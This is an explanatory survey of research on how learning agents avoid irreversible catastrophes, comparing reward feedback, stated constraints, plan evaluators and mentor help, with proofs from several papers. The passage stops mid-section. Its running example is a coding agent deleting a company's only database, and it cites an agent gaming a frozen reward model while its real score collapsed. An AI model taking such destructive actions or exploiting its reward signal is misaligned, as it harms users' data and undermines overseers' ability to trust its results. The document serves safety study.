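# Learning to avoid catastrophic actions: training by reward compared with specifying goals in advance

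## Irreversible mistakes and four ways to avoid them

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by giving it a number that grades the result of each action, then making actions like the well-graded ones more likely. Nobody has to tell the system the right action beforehand, so the method is useful where people can recognise a good result more easily than they can describe how to get one. But it relies on the system getting another try. A catastrophe is an outcome whose harm, at whatever scale, nothing the system does later can repair, so a bad grade for it may come too late to help. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses the word in the same sense, giving the example of a self-driving car that cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterwards.

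AI safety researchers have treated avoiding irreversible mistakes as a separate problem for about ten years. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed it as "safe exploration", one of five practical research problems. *Learning with catastrophes* (2016) offered a general model of catastrophic failure.

### A coding agent and a full disk

A coding agent is a program in which a language model writes commands, runs them and reads the output. Suppose a user asks one to free disk space on a company's server. The agent lists the largest files and finds two it could delete. One is a cache of temporary copies that the software rebuilds when it needs them. The other is the only copy of a database that holds the company's customer records. Deleting either takes one command and frees the same space, but deleting the cache slows the server for an hour, while deleting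 the database loses the records permanently. Coding agents have deleted real files that people needed.

The agent is whatever chooses the actions, here the language model together with the program that runs its commands. The state is the situation in which it chooses, including which files exist, what they contain and how full the disk is. An action is a single choice, such as a delete command. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation. In a language-model agent, training stores that rule in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The reward is the score for a step, such as one point per gigabyte freed. Exploration means trying actions whose results are unknown to learn from them, such as deleting an unfamiliar folder to see whether anything breaks.

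A Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each possible next state given the present state and action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. The server fits this description only if the state includes everything that matters, such as whether there is a backup on another machine, which the agent often cannot see.

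An action is irreversible if no later action can restore the earlier state of the world. Some irreversible actions are harmless, such as deleting an old log that nobody will ever read. A trap is a state, or a set of states, that the agent cannot leave and in which it does badly.

Regret measures how much worse an agent does than a reference policy. *Logarithmic Regret of Exploration in Average Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the usual formula, T·g* − (R₁ + … + R_T), where T is the number of steps, g* is the best policy's average reward per step, and R₁ to R_T are the rewards the agent collected. A "no-regret" learner is one whose total regret grows more slowly than T, so its average loss per step shrinks towards zero. An agent that wastes 100 points on one mistake and then matches the best policy still has no regret in this sense, because 100/T goes to zero. But if an agent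 deletes the database and then collects 1 point per step where the best policy collects 5, its average loss approaches 4 points per step. The paper applies the no-regret standard only to "communicating" environments, where the agent can get from any state to any other, so no loss of this kind is permanent. Plaut and colleagues drop that restriction and measure regret against a mentor, a supervisor the agent can ask what to do in its current situation.

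### When a deletion is permanent

Whether the company can get its records back depends on more than the command. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three requirements for exact restoration. A full record of the earlier state must exist. Whoever restores it must already have the authority to write that state back without another person's help. No outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. Last night's backup is incomplete if customers have placed orders since. If a perfect backup sits in an account that the agent cannot open, the agent lacks the authority to restore it. The third requirement is not met if customers have already received notices that their accounts do not exist, because restoring the file does not unsend those notices.

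Undoing an action can also do damage. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, restoring a saved copy of a whole file recovered the original text but erased what another writer had added in the meantime. Dropping a newly created database table made the database look exactly as it had before the agent acted, but it also erased a row that someone else had added to the table.

According to *Revisable by Design* (2026), a system can always cut an agent's context, the text it has read and produced so far, back to an earlier point, but it can restore the outside world only in part. For example, removing a delete command from the context does not restore the deleted database. The paper also counts an action as irreversible when compensating for it is possible but would take too many resources, which is a looser test than requiring that recovery be impossible. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that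 a chatbot's user can usually notice a wrong answer and discard it. A wrong action, however, has already changed something outside the conversation, and an early irreversible step limits the corrections available at every later step.

### Learning after the event and predicting before it

Experienced reward is a score an agent receives after acting, based on what happened. If an agent deletes a database, its score drops, and training makes that deletion less likely in similar situations. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, call feedback on an agent's own behaviour "only reactive" because it comes after the action. They argue that to prevent unacceptable outcomes, people must be able to mark them as undesirable before they occur.

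In model-free learning, the agent learns which actions tend to score well in which situations, without predicting their outcomes. For example, "delete the largest file" may have a high average score from a hundred earlier jobs. Model-based learning adds a world model, which predicts what an action will lead to. The agent uses it to predict the result of each candidate action, scores those results and picks the action with the best score. If the model predicts that deleting the database will prevent the company's application from starting, and the score counts that as bad, the agent can reject the command without ever running it.

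Both of those conditions can fail. Leike and colleagues require the scoring to be accurate in states the agent has never visited, but they add that machine-learning models typically give meaningful predictions only on inputs like those in their training data. Prediction lets the agent avoid experiencing the event, but the prediction has to be accurate even though the data may not include any such event.

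Model-free learners can also avoid some mistakes they have never made, because they generalise. An agent that loses a worthless database on a test machine can become less likely to delete a valuable one. A language model has also been trained on a great deal of text about what delete commands do, so its policy can reflect outcomes it never caused, even when no part of the system explicitly predicts them. Amodei and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to learn about tigers and can buy either a tiger or a book. It takes very little prior knowledge to see that the book is safer, but common exploration methods don't use even that much. Some occasionally choose actions at random, while others treat untried actions optimistically, which favours deleting an unfamiliar folder because the agent hasn't tried it before.

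### The four routes

Information about a catastrophe can reach an agent by four routes, which differ in what somebody must already know.

| Route | Information it needs | Who supplies it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced reward | A low score for the harm, or for a smaller or simulated harm that resembles it | The environment, or whoever grades the result | After the action |
| Goal or constraint stated in advance | A description of what to achieve or avoid | The designer or the user | Before the agent starts |
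| Plan evaluator | A forecast of what the proposed action would do, and a standard for judging it | A model, a set of programmed checks, or both | Between the proposal and the action |
| Help from a mentor | The right action in the present situation | A supervisor | When the agent asks, before it acts |

Learning from experienced reward requires the least foresight. The people who train the agent need not know that databases matter, as long as something registers the damage. However, the agent must cause damage before it can learn to avoid it. Engineers usually limit the harm by training on a disposable copy of the server, which they can restart after every disaster. Amodei and colleagues expect that some exploration in the real world will probably always be necessary, because simulators do not capture every complex situation. In the real world, without further assumptions, the agent cannot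 tell whether an untried action will lead to lasting gain or lasting ruin, which Plaut and colleagues call the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

Stating a constraint in advance avoids the need for an agent to learn from a first catastrophic mistake. A constraint is a condition the agent must satisfy however much reward it gives up, such as "never delete a file that has no second copy". Amodei and colleagues describe a robot helicopter whose programmers override its learned policy with a fixed collision-avoidance routine whenever it flies too close to the ground. They write that this works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them, but they doubt that anyone could do the same for an agent that runs a power grid. Similarly, a rule that protects every database and its backup on the server can leave out the small key file needed to decrypt the backup.

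A plan evaluator is a model or procedure that judges an action or plan before the agent carries it out. *POLAR* (2026), a study of risk prevention for agents that call software tools, includes a simple one for comparison, in which a language model receives the name and arguments of a proposed call and outputs one word, "reversible" or "irreversible". The prompt doesn't show whether a backup exists, so for the database the answer would be a guess. *POLAR*'s own method uses a snapshot of the current state to search for a sequence of actions that would undo the proposed one, and assigns a score of zero to any step with side effects outside the system.

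A mentor can help an agent avoid a catastrophe without describing it. Plaut and colleagues imagine a doctor who oversees AI surgeons and takes over in tricky cases, which shows the agent what to do without it having to try the alternatives. Their agent must also become self-sufficient, so the rate at which it asks for help must fall towards zero. Safety then depends on the agent asking at the right moments. It will not ask before deleting the company's live database if it mistakes it for one of the test databases it has deleted many times. Amodei and colleagues also worry that an agent may need to check too many actions, or check them too fast, for a person to keep up.

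### How the routes combine

A reward model is a model trained to score behaviour or outcomes in place of a human judge or a fixed formula. In the scheme of Leike and colleagues, the reward model learns to reproduce a user's feedback, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy to score well. The same reward model can also be used at run time, when the policy no longer changes. In "best-of-N" selection, the policy produces N candidates and the system uses the one the reward model scores highest. Because the policy's weights stay the same, *RewardBench 2* (2025) classes this as a use of extra computation at run time, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that it "is not training". *SCI-PRM* (2026) uses one reward model both to choose among attempts at a scientific problem and to supply the reward for training a model that uses tools.

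Best-of-N selection can prevent permanent harm only if it happens before any candidate acts on the live system. If five candidate runs have already executed their commands on the live server, picking the best one does not restore a database that another run deleted. The candidates have to be plans, or runs on a disposable copy. Best-of-N also returns a candidate even when all of them are bad, so a filter that can reject every candidate works better in that case. In AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), a podcast interview, Ziegler describes a classifier that screened the output of a text generator his team had not retrained. The system kept drawing samples until the classifier accepted one.

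A policy trained with a reward model can act without it afterward, so training adds no computation at run time. But the policy can learn to exploit the reward model's errors. Leike and colleagues reproduce an Atari experiment in which an agent trained against a frozen reward model earned ever higher scores from it while its real game score collapsed. Run-time screening checks each proposed action separately, which takes additional computation every time. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes a case where a catastrophe detector is practical to use during training but would take far too many resources to run on all of the trained model's outputs. Both training and screening are limited by the quality of the reward model's scores, and *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes the success of run-time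 selection as dependent on the quality of the reward model.

A reward model can also score a delete command that never runs, and the training procedure can use that score to adjust the policy. The agent then learns from reward without deleting anything. Training by reward therefore does not always require a catastrophe to happen first.

Designers can also teach a stated rule through reward. Amodei and colleagues consider a robot that may knock over a vase while carrying a box. A designer who thinks of the vase can penalize breaking it, but can't do the same for every other object of the kind. Other rewards can also outweigh a penalty. Suppose the coding agent earns one point per gigabyte freed and loses 100 points for deleting a database. Deleting a 300-gigabyte database then earns it a net 200 points. Leike and colleagues suggest blocking some actions outright for this reason, which means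 people must work out which actions to block. Leike and colleagues also suggest that an agent defer to a human when the reward model is very uncertain, which combines the plan evaluator with the mentor.

### What proofs, experiments and records can establish

A proof covers every environment that satisfies its assumptions, including ones with catastrophes that nobody has seen yet, but it cannot show that a particular server satisfies those assumptions. Plaut and colleagues assume that the agent can measure how similar two states are and apply what it knows about one to the other, less reliably the more they differ. Under a poor measure, two folders may look almost identical because their paths differ by one character, even though one may hold the only copy of the database.

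Experimenters can destroy a simulated database thousands of times, changing one part of the system and comparing the results. Rare events are harder to study. If an agent completes 1,000 independent test runs without a harmful deletion, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000 at the 95 per cent confidence level, because (1 − 0.003)^1000 is roughly 0.05. At that rate, about 300 databases would be lost over 100,000 real jobs. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble the real jobs. The Alignment Research Center expresses the quantity of interest as the probability that a detector flags the model's output on inputs from a particular distribution, and this probability can change if the distribution does. Waghmare and Sufi likewise do not take their recovery experiments as evidence of less harm in production.

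Field records describe work done with real permissions, real data and people in a hurry. One well-documented deletion is enough to refute a claim that such a thing cannot happen. Estimating how often it happens also requires counting the jobs that went well, and averted disasters leave fewer traces than completed ones. Records also don't show what a different system would have done. Waghmare and Sufi had this problem when they counted the points in 2,158 recorded benchmark runs where an approval gate would have stopped to ask a person, because a real refusal might have changed everything the agent did next.

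## Proofs about learning by trial when a mistake is permanent

### Two untried actions

The simplest proof in this area concerns a single, irreversible choice between two actions that an agent has never tried. One action leads to a reward of 1 on every later step, and the other leads to a reward of 0. Plaut and colleagues describe this as the "Heaven or Hell" problem. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, a text on the theory of general-purpose learning agents, formalizes it with two environments.

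In environment A, action 1 leads permanently to heaven, where every step earns one point, and action 0 leads permanently to hell, where no step earns any. In environment B the actions are swapped. The job lasts m steps, so an agent that knows its environment collects m points. An agent that doesn't know has seen nothing before its first action, so it must choose the same way in both environments. If it picks action 1, it gets m points in A and none in B, and picking action 0 reverses those scores. Either way, its regret, the number of points it loses by not knowing its environment, is m in one of the two. That is a loss of one point per step, however long the job lasts.

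Choosing at random helps only a little. An agent that picks action 1 with probability p expects p·m points in A and (1 − p)·m in B, and the smaller of these is never more than m/2. A coin toss reaches this limit but leads to hell half the time. A better learning algorithm would not raise the limit, because the agent makes the decisive choice before it has anything to learn from.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses a version in which the agent keeps earning 1 point a step as long as it takes action a, but falls into a trap where it earns nothing if it ever takes action b. Swapping a and b gives a second environment, and every algorithm has regret that grows in proportion to time in at least one of the two.

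Now suppose the agent also has an action it knows is harmless, which earns half a point per step. If it always takes this action, it is certain to avoid hell, much as a coding agent can leave an unfamiliar folder alone. But it then earns half a point less per step than the best policy in both A and B. The agent can therefore be safe, but it cannot also guarantee that it will do nearly as well as possible. One reliable piece of outside information, such as a note identifying the fatal action, would make both possible.

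### How standard guarantees avoid the problem

Many learning algorithms have proofs that their average regret shrinks to zero. Most of these proofs assume resets or an environment without traps, or they measure regret in a way that ignores past errors.

With resets, the agent works in episodes and returns to the starting state after each one. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (2026) gives an example where only one of N possible first actions is valid. Any other sends the agent to a "cemetery" state, where it earns nothing until the episode ends after H steps. The paper proves that, for some choice of the valid action, any algorithm has an expected regret of at least (H/4)·min(T, N) over T episodes. With 100 actions and 50-step episodes, this bound reaches 1,250 points after 100 episodes, equivalent to 25 lost episodes. But an agent that tries the actions in turn loses at most 99 episodes, so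 its average regret per episode goes to zero, although it may have entered the cemetery state dozens of times. Without resets, a random first guess would leave the agent there permanently 99 times in 100. A reset requires someone outside the agent to restore the world to its earlier state, which is impossible if, for example, every copy of a customer record has been deleted.

Other proofs assume a communicating environment, or at least one where the agent can always return to the states that matter in the long run. *A Bit of Freedom Goes a Long Way* (2025) cites a regret bound by Bartlett and Tewari of order Λ·S·√(A·T) for such environments, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and T the number of steps. Λ is an upper limit on the "bias span", roughly the most total reward an agent can lose by starting in a bad state rather than a good one. With 10 states, 4 actions and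 a million steps, the bound is about 20,000·Λ, leaving out constants and logarithms. If a bad start loses the agent at most 1 point, that is 2% of the million points at stake. If it can lose the agent 50 points, the bound reaches a million, so it no longer rules out losing all of them.

An algorithm also does better if it is given the bias span in advance. *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (2026) constructs two nearly identical environments, each with two states and two actions. If an algorithm without prior knowledge keeps its regret below T/2 in one environment, it incurs a loss in the other that grows with the bias span. An algorithm given the information that the span is small can skip the exploration that causes this loss.

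The assumption that the agent can return is sometimes necessary. *Online Resource Allocation with an Endogenous Markov State* (2026) studies how to allocate a limited resource when each decision affects the state in which later requests arrive. Unless every state can be reached from every other under the best policy, no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret across all such problems. The paper gives a case where the loss is at least T/4.

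The remaining approach is to judge an agent only against what it can still achieve. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) call an agent strongly asymptotically optimal if its expected future reward approaches the best that any policy could obtain from the agent's current situation. For weak asymptotic optimality, the gap only has to vanish on average over time. An agent that has just entered hell meets both standards, because no policy could do better from there. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge this and consider it unavoidable when learning in environments with traps. Kosoy finds the same effect in a common definition of episodic regret, which takes the results of earlier episodes as given.

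*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* suggests counting the wrong choice in Heaven or Hell as one wrong decision instead of m lost points, because the agent had too little information to choose correctly. This is fair to the agent, but it doesn't reduce the harm to a company whose records are gone. The paper also identifies problems where trial and error is harmless because the agent's output doesn't affect what happens next. Weather forecasting is an example, since wrong forecasts don't change the weather.

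### Why guaranteed optimality requires risky exploration

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) object to the assumption that an environment has no traps. An algorithm that assumes measurement noise follows a bell curve often fails only slightly when the real noise differs, they argue, but an algorithm that assumes there are no traps may fail catastrophically when there are some. They then ask what happens to an agent that is still guaranteed to become optimal eventually when this assumption is dropped.

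Their agent could be in any environment whose probabilities a computer can calculate. The environment need not repeat its states and never restarts. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The value of a course of action is its expected future reward, with later rewards counting for less, scaled so that receiving the maximum reward forever has a value of 1. The agent must be asymptotically optimal in every such environment. Lattimore and Hutter had shown that no deterministic policy can be strongly asymptotically optimal even across only the deterministic ones, at least when a computer can calculate how much later rewards count. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) presents an agent, Inq, that is strongly asymptotically optimal when it plans over a bounded horizon. Inq decides partly at random when to explore, and explores more when it expects to learn more.

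The theorem also requires what Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven Assumption, which says that in the true environment no course of action has a value that approaches 1. The agent may receive the maximum reward infinitely often, but not almost continuously. Under this condition, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, see any given event either happen or become inaccessible. An event becomes inaccessible when the agent stops meeting recognisable situations in which some fixed plan would cause the event with at least some fixed probability. Cohen and colleagues apply this to the agent's own destruction. If destruction becomes inaccessible, they call the agent incapacitated, because an advanced agent in the real world that has no way to destroy itself must have lost much of its power to act. For weakly asymptotically optimal agents, they prove a slightly weaker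 result, in which opportunities to cause the event need only stop making up a lasting share of the agent's time.

The proof first shows that such an agent must try everything over and over. Suppose that a coding agent keeps coming across unfamiliar folders, deletes five of them and then never deletes another. Imagine a second environment that behaves like the real one until the sixth deletion and gives the maximum reward forever after it. The agent never makes a sixth deletion, so it sees the same things in both environments. In the second one, however, the best policy has a value of 1 whenever an unfamiliar folder turns up, while the No Heaven Assumption keeps the agent's value below 1. The agent is therefore not asymptotically optimal in the second environment, which contradicts the guarantee. The same argument works for any finite number of deletions and for plans of any length that a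 computer could follow.

If a plan destroys the agent with probability at least ε each time, the agent's chance of surviving k separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)^k. The agent makes infinitely many attempts as long as the opportunity keeps returning, so this chance falls to zero. *AIXIjs* (2017), which describes demonstration software for agents of this type, likewise notes that in uncertain environments with traps, an agent can be asymptotically optimal only if it explores boldly enough to fall into them eventually.

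The theorem concerns only the limit, so an agent could act safely for a million years without contradicting it. For some events, becoming inaccessible is also a good outcome. For example, an administrator could remove the agent's permission to delete the company's database before any data is lost, which is consistent with the theorem. The records would then be safe because of what the administrator knew, and the agent's learning would have contributed nothing.

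The result also depends heavily on requiring the agent to be optimal in every computable environment, including ones nobody would take seriously, such as one where the sixth deletion opens the gates of heaven. Cohen and colleagues give the example of one author who wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, accepting that he might be missing something. An agent that reasons this way is no longer guaranteed to be optimal in every computable environment.

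AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs all computable explanations of what it has seen and picks the action with the best expected reward, can behave like this. In an example by Cohen and colleagues, a simplified version chooses at each step between a safe action with a reward of 0.5 and a gamble with a reward of 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on. The agent starts with a probability of 1/2 that the date never comes and 1/4 that it has already come, and each step's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the previous step's. Gambling once at the start is worth 0.25·1 + 0.75·0.9·0.5 = 0.5875, which beats 0.5. After a failed gamble at step 100, the probability that the date never comes is 102/103. Another gamble is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent stops for good. This example involves no danger, but an agent can decline a possibly fatal test for the same reason. To do so, it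 needs a sensible prior belief about the danger that did not come from trial.

### Random exploration over a thousand steps

Practical exploration methods are cruder, and their risks are easy to calculate when the danger is simple. Suppose an agent has learned a perfect policy, which never picks a fatal action, but still takes a random action on 1% of its steps. If one of the ten available actions is always fatal, the risk of death per step is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. The chance of surviving 1,000 steps is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, and after 693 steps the agent is as likely to be dead as alive. To have a 99% chance of surviving 1,000 steps, it would have to cut random actions to 0.01% of steps.

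Engineers often reduce exploration over time. If the agent acts at random with probability 1/t on step t, its chance of survival is about 47% after 1,000 steps and 24% after a million, and keeps falling towards zero. With probability 1/t² instead, the agent has about an 84% chance of surviving forever. But it would then take fewer than two random actions on average over its lifetime, which is hardly enough to learn what ten actions do. In this example, the agent has a chance of surviving forever only if its random exploration tapers off too fast for it to learn much.

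As with the earlier 1,000 clean test runs, n independent trials without a catastrophe also rule out only rates above about 3/n, at 95% confidence. The agent with the 0.001 risk passes a 1,000-step test 37% of the time. Suppose a company plans a million steps and will accept a 1% chance of a catastrophe over the whole run. The risk per step must then be no more than about 1 in 100 million, and showing this by trials alone takes about 300 million trials without a failure. The agent must also stay the same throughout those trials, but a learning agent keeps changing.

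### When an agent has only seen itself survive

Someone who runs 1,000 copies of that agent for 1,000 steps each will see about 632 of them die and can estimate the risk quite well, but each of the roughly 368 survivors has a record of 1,000 uneventful steps. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) prove what an agent such as AIXI comes to believe when its own survival is all it can observe.

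Martin and colleagues define death as the point after which the agent sees nothing more and takes no more actions. AIXI's model of the world assigns probabilities to everything AIXI might see next, and these may add up to less than 1. If they add up to 0.99, Martin and colleagues interpret the missing 0.01 as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying on that step. They prove that, for an agent that maximises expected reward, this is equivalent to a model with a permanent death state in which the reward is always 0.

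Death has a value of 0 that nobody chose, and that value affects whether an agent avoids death or seeks it. An agent that knows its environment and receives only non-negative rewards avoids certain immediate death as long as some other action has a positive expected reward. If all its rewards are negative, it seeks death because 0 is then the highest score available. Subtracting the same number from every reward makes no difference to most learners, but shifting this agent's rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 makes it seek death instead of avoiding it.

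AIXI has to learn how dangerous its environment is. Martin and colleagues compare its belief in the true, risky environment with its belief in a safe twin, which shows the agent the same things in the same proportions but never kills it. Each time AIXI survives a step that could have killed it, its belief shifts from the risky environment towards the twin. Only its own death could count as evidence for the risky environment, and it learns nothing from that. If the risk is 0.001 per step, and AIXI considers only these two environments and starts with equal belief in both, its belief in the risky one falls to 27% after 1,000 steps and to less than 1% after 5,000. AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying on the course it actually takes goes to zero whatever the true risk is.

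This false confidence comes from taking risks. Martin and colleagues give the example of an agent that can stay on safe ground or jump off a cliff. As long as it never jumps, the deadly environment and the safe twin predict the same observations, so its belief that jumping is dangerous does not change. An agent can keep a justified fear indefinitely by acting on it, but only if it has that fear at the start.

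### Simulation, near misses and human data

One way to teach an agent about a danger before it meets one is to train it in a simulator, a model of the environment in which dying has no lasting effect. In Heaven or Hell, the agent could try both actions in the simulator and remember the results. It would then depend on the simulator being right about which action is fatal. If the designers got it backwards, the agent would certainly go to hell, whereas a coin toss would have given it an even chance. Smaller errors also add up. Suppose the simulator misrepresents one real situation in a thousand, and what the agent learned is fatal there. If the situations are independent, its chance of surviving 1,000 of them is again 37%, and more practice in the same simulator doesn't improve it.

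Kosoy doubts that simulators capture enough of the physical world for tasks such as surgery, rescue work or flying an expensive spacecraft. Plaut and colleagues accept that one could train an agent entirely in settings where every error is recoverable, but argue that a sufficiently general agent will inevitably meet real-world situations that its training did not contain. For example, if every folder called "old" on a test server holds rubbish, the coding agent learns to delete such folders, and it then destroys data on a live server where "old" holds the only copy of last year's accounts. Experiments are needed to show how far simulated practice carries over in particular cases.

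Near misses are a more promising source of feedback for an agent that has to learn on the job. A delete command that fails because a file is locked, or a robot's brief skid on ice, causes little damage but can still earn a low reward. The agent can learn from these to avoid large harms if the small ones are similar enough for it to generalise. But some catastrophes happen without a near miss first. An agent can delete a database at the first attempt, without an error message, and Heaven or Hell has no near misses.

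An agent may hear a clear warning and still not learn what it warns of. In one example environment, each step has a 90% chance of being uneventful, a 9% chance of setting off an alarm and a 1% chance of killing the agent. Its safe twin never kills the agent, and steps there are uneventful 90.9% of the time and set off an alarm 9.1% of the time. Because an alarm is slightly more likely in the twin, the reasoning of Martin and colleagues implies that an agent that hears one and survives should become slightly more confident that alarms are harmless. People know that alarms signal danger because they have records of alarms that others did not survive, or because they understand how the machine works. A designer can pass this knowledge on by penalizing the agent for alarms, but then the agent gets the link between alarms and catastrophe from the designer, not from the near miss.

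Human data can supply that link directly. It includes accounts of disasters that killed or ruined people, so an agent can learn from them without repeating them. It also shows what experienced people do in ordinary situations. Kosoy observes that people already have the knowledge needed for any task they can do, and that the challenge is to transfer it to the algorithm. Much of this knowledge is complex, hard to formalise and partly intuitive. She prefers to let the agent ask an adviser while it works, but guarantees for this approach also depend on assumptions.

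The same data can mislead an agent whose situation differs from that of the people in it. An engineer may run a clean-up command because the company makes a backup every night. The log shows the command but probably not the backup, so an agent that copies the engineer on a server without backups loses the data. The log also doesn't show why people didn't take other actions. Cohen and colleagues believe that in many complex environments people avoid some very dangerous sequences of actions merely because these are complicated and unfamiliar, and that the same people might not recognise the danger if they saw it. An agent that stays with recorded actions avoids these sequences too, but one that looks for something better than people have tried must choose among actions the data doesn't cover, some of which may be permanent mistakes.

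## Proofs about learning with a mentor or built-in caution

Reliable outside information, such as a mentor's advice, can save an agent from a fatal guess. Over a long run the agent needs it repeatedly, because it keeps meeting new situations and the world never resets. But if the agent asks constantly, the mentor ends up doing the job. The target in most of the proofs below is therefore an agent that does about as well as the mentor and asks for help on a share of steps that shrinks towards zero.

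### Survival as a product of chances

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent whose only aim is to avoid catastrophe. On each of T steps, the agent sees a situation x and either chooses an action y itself or asks a mentor, who shows it the action that the mentor's fixed policy picks for x. The payoff μ(x, y) of an action is the probability of getting through the step without a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The probability of getting through the whole run without one is the product of the T payoffs, and regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's.

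In this model, the agent never sees a payoff. Someone who deletes a folder and finds nothing broken learns that no catastrophe happened, but not whether the risk was 2% or zero. The agent therefore learns nothing from reward and gets all its information from the mentor's answers.

Multiplying the payoffs reveals risks that averaging them hides. Suppose an agent has a 1/T risk of catastrophe on each step of a T-step run. Its average risk goes to zero as runs get longer, but its chance of surviving the run is (1 − 1/T)^T, which is about 37% whether T is 100, 10,000 or a million. If the risk per step is instead T^(−1.5), it is one in a million at T = 10,000, and the total risk over the run is about 1%. At T = 1,000,000, the total falls to about 0.1%. Many standard learning algorithms only guarantee that total regret grows no faster than about √T. If that regret consisted of risk, it could total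 about 100 at T = 10,000, or 1% per step. An agent with a 1% risk on each step has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of surviving the first 1,000 steps.

Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total regret to go to zero as T grows. The total is smaller for longer planned runs, rather than shrinking during a run, because the designers set the agent's caution according to T, and an agent that will run for longer must be more careful from its first step.

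Low regret does little to ensure safety if the mentor is dangerous. A mentor with a 0.001 risk of catastrophe per step has about one chance in 22,000 of avoiding catastrophe for 10,000 steps, so even an agent that causes a catastrophe immediately has almost no regret. Plaut and colleagues suggest that people should perhaps avoid a high-stakes application if they cannot find a mentor who is almost always safe.

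The agent also needs a way to apply an answer beyond the situation in which it got it. Plaut and colleagues call their assumption "local generalization". Writing π(x) for the mentor's action in situation x, they assume that

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L·‖x − x′‖

for every pair of situations x and x′. The left side is what the agent loses in x by using the answer it got in x′. The right side is the distance between the two situations times a fixed number L. If L is 1 and the distance is 0.001, borrowing the answer lowers the chance of surviving the step by at most 0.1 percentage points.

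### Why asking rarely can be fatal

Even under this assumption, no algorithm is safe in general if the share of steps on which it asks the mentor for help shrinks to zero. Plaut and colleagues prove that in the worst case such an algorithm's regret approaches 1, meaning that the agent is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

In the construction, each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, an interval split into f equal sections. In each section, one of the two actions is perfectly safe. The other carries a risk that is zero at the section's edges and rises to L/(2f) in the middle. Because both actions are safe at the edges, the safe action can change from one section to the next without violating local generalization. The agent therefore learns nothing about neighbouring sections from an answer in one section.

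With a million steps, L = 1 and 10,000 sections, an agent that asks 1,000 questions leaves at least 9,000 sections without one. It has to guess in those sections and is wrong about half the time, so it takes about 450,000 wrong actions. Each carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000. These risks add up to about 11, so the agent's chance of survival is about 1 in 77,000.

More sections would not always lower the chance of survival. With a million sections, a wrong action has a risk of at most 1 in 2 million, and half that on average, so even an agent that is wrong every time survives with a probability of about 78%. The proof uses far more sections than questions and far fewer sections than steps, which is always possible in long enough runs when the ratio of questions to steps shrinks to zero.

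### When the agent can learn the mentor's rule

The mentor in that construction follows no pattern from one section to the next. The positive theorem applies when the agent knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's and is simple enough to learn. Plaut and colleagues measure simplicity in two standard ways.

When there are two possible actions, the VC dimension of a class of policies is the largest number of situations for which every combination of actions matches some policy in the class. Policies of the form "delete files older than c days" have a VC dimension of 1, because none of them deletes a newer file while keeping an older one. In the negative construction, the VC dimension equals the number of sections, so it grows without limit.

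The Littlestone dimension is roughly the number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best possible learner by choosing situations one at a time. For the file-age policies it is infinite, since the opponent can always pick an age in the range where the learner is still unsure. The opponent cannot keep doing this if situations are "σ-smooth", meaning that no set of them is more than 1/σ times as likely as in a uniform draw.

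The theorem guarantees that total regret and the share of questions both go to zero if the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, or if it has a finite VC dimension and the situations are smooth. Plaut and colleagues leave open whether a finite VC dimension is enough against an unrestricted opponent.

Their algorithm first replaces the policy class with a finite set of policies that approximates it, and gives each one the same weight. On each step it works as follows:

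1. With a fixed small probability, the agent asks the mentor, however familiar the situation. It then lowers the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
2. Otherwise it draws one policy at random, favouring those with more weight, and looks at the action that this policy proposes.
3. It searches its record of the mentor's answers for the most similar situation in which the mentor took the same action. If even that one is further away than a set distance, it asks the mentor and records the answer.
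4. If there is one close enough, it carries out the proposed action.

Step 3 counts only answers with the proposed action. For example, if a coding agent is about to delete a folder, the mentor's decision to keep a nearly identical folder does not count as evidence that the deletion is safe.

The weights keep wrong actions rare, and the distance check limits how much risk each one adds. Suppose a single number describes each situation, T is a million and L is 1. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the algorithm sets the distance limit at 0.0001 and queries the mentor at random on 10% of steps. The agent takes about 100 wrong actions, each adding at most 0.0001 to the risk, so the total extra risk is at most about 1%. The agent does not need to know L. Because it never sees payoffs, the guarantee holds simultaneously for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization.

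### From survival to high reward

An agent can avoid catastrophe and still be useless, so in their 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues add an ordinary reward between 0 and 1 on each step. The agent's actions determine which states come next, the environment never resets, and some states may be traps. They compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would earn on a separate run from the same start. If the agent enters a trap the mentor would have avoided, the reward it loses on later steps also counts against it.

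The proof consists of three reductions, each of which turns a solution to one problem into a solution to the next:

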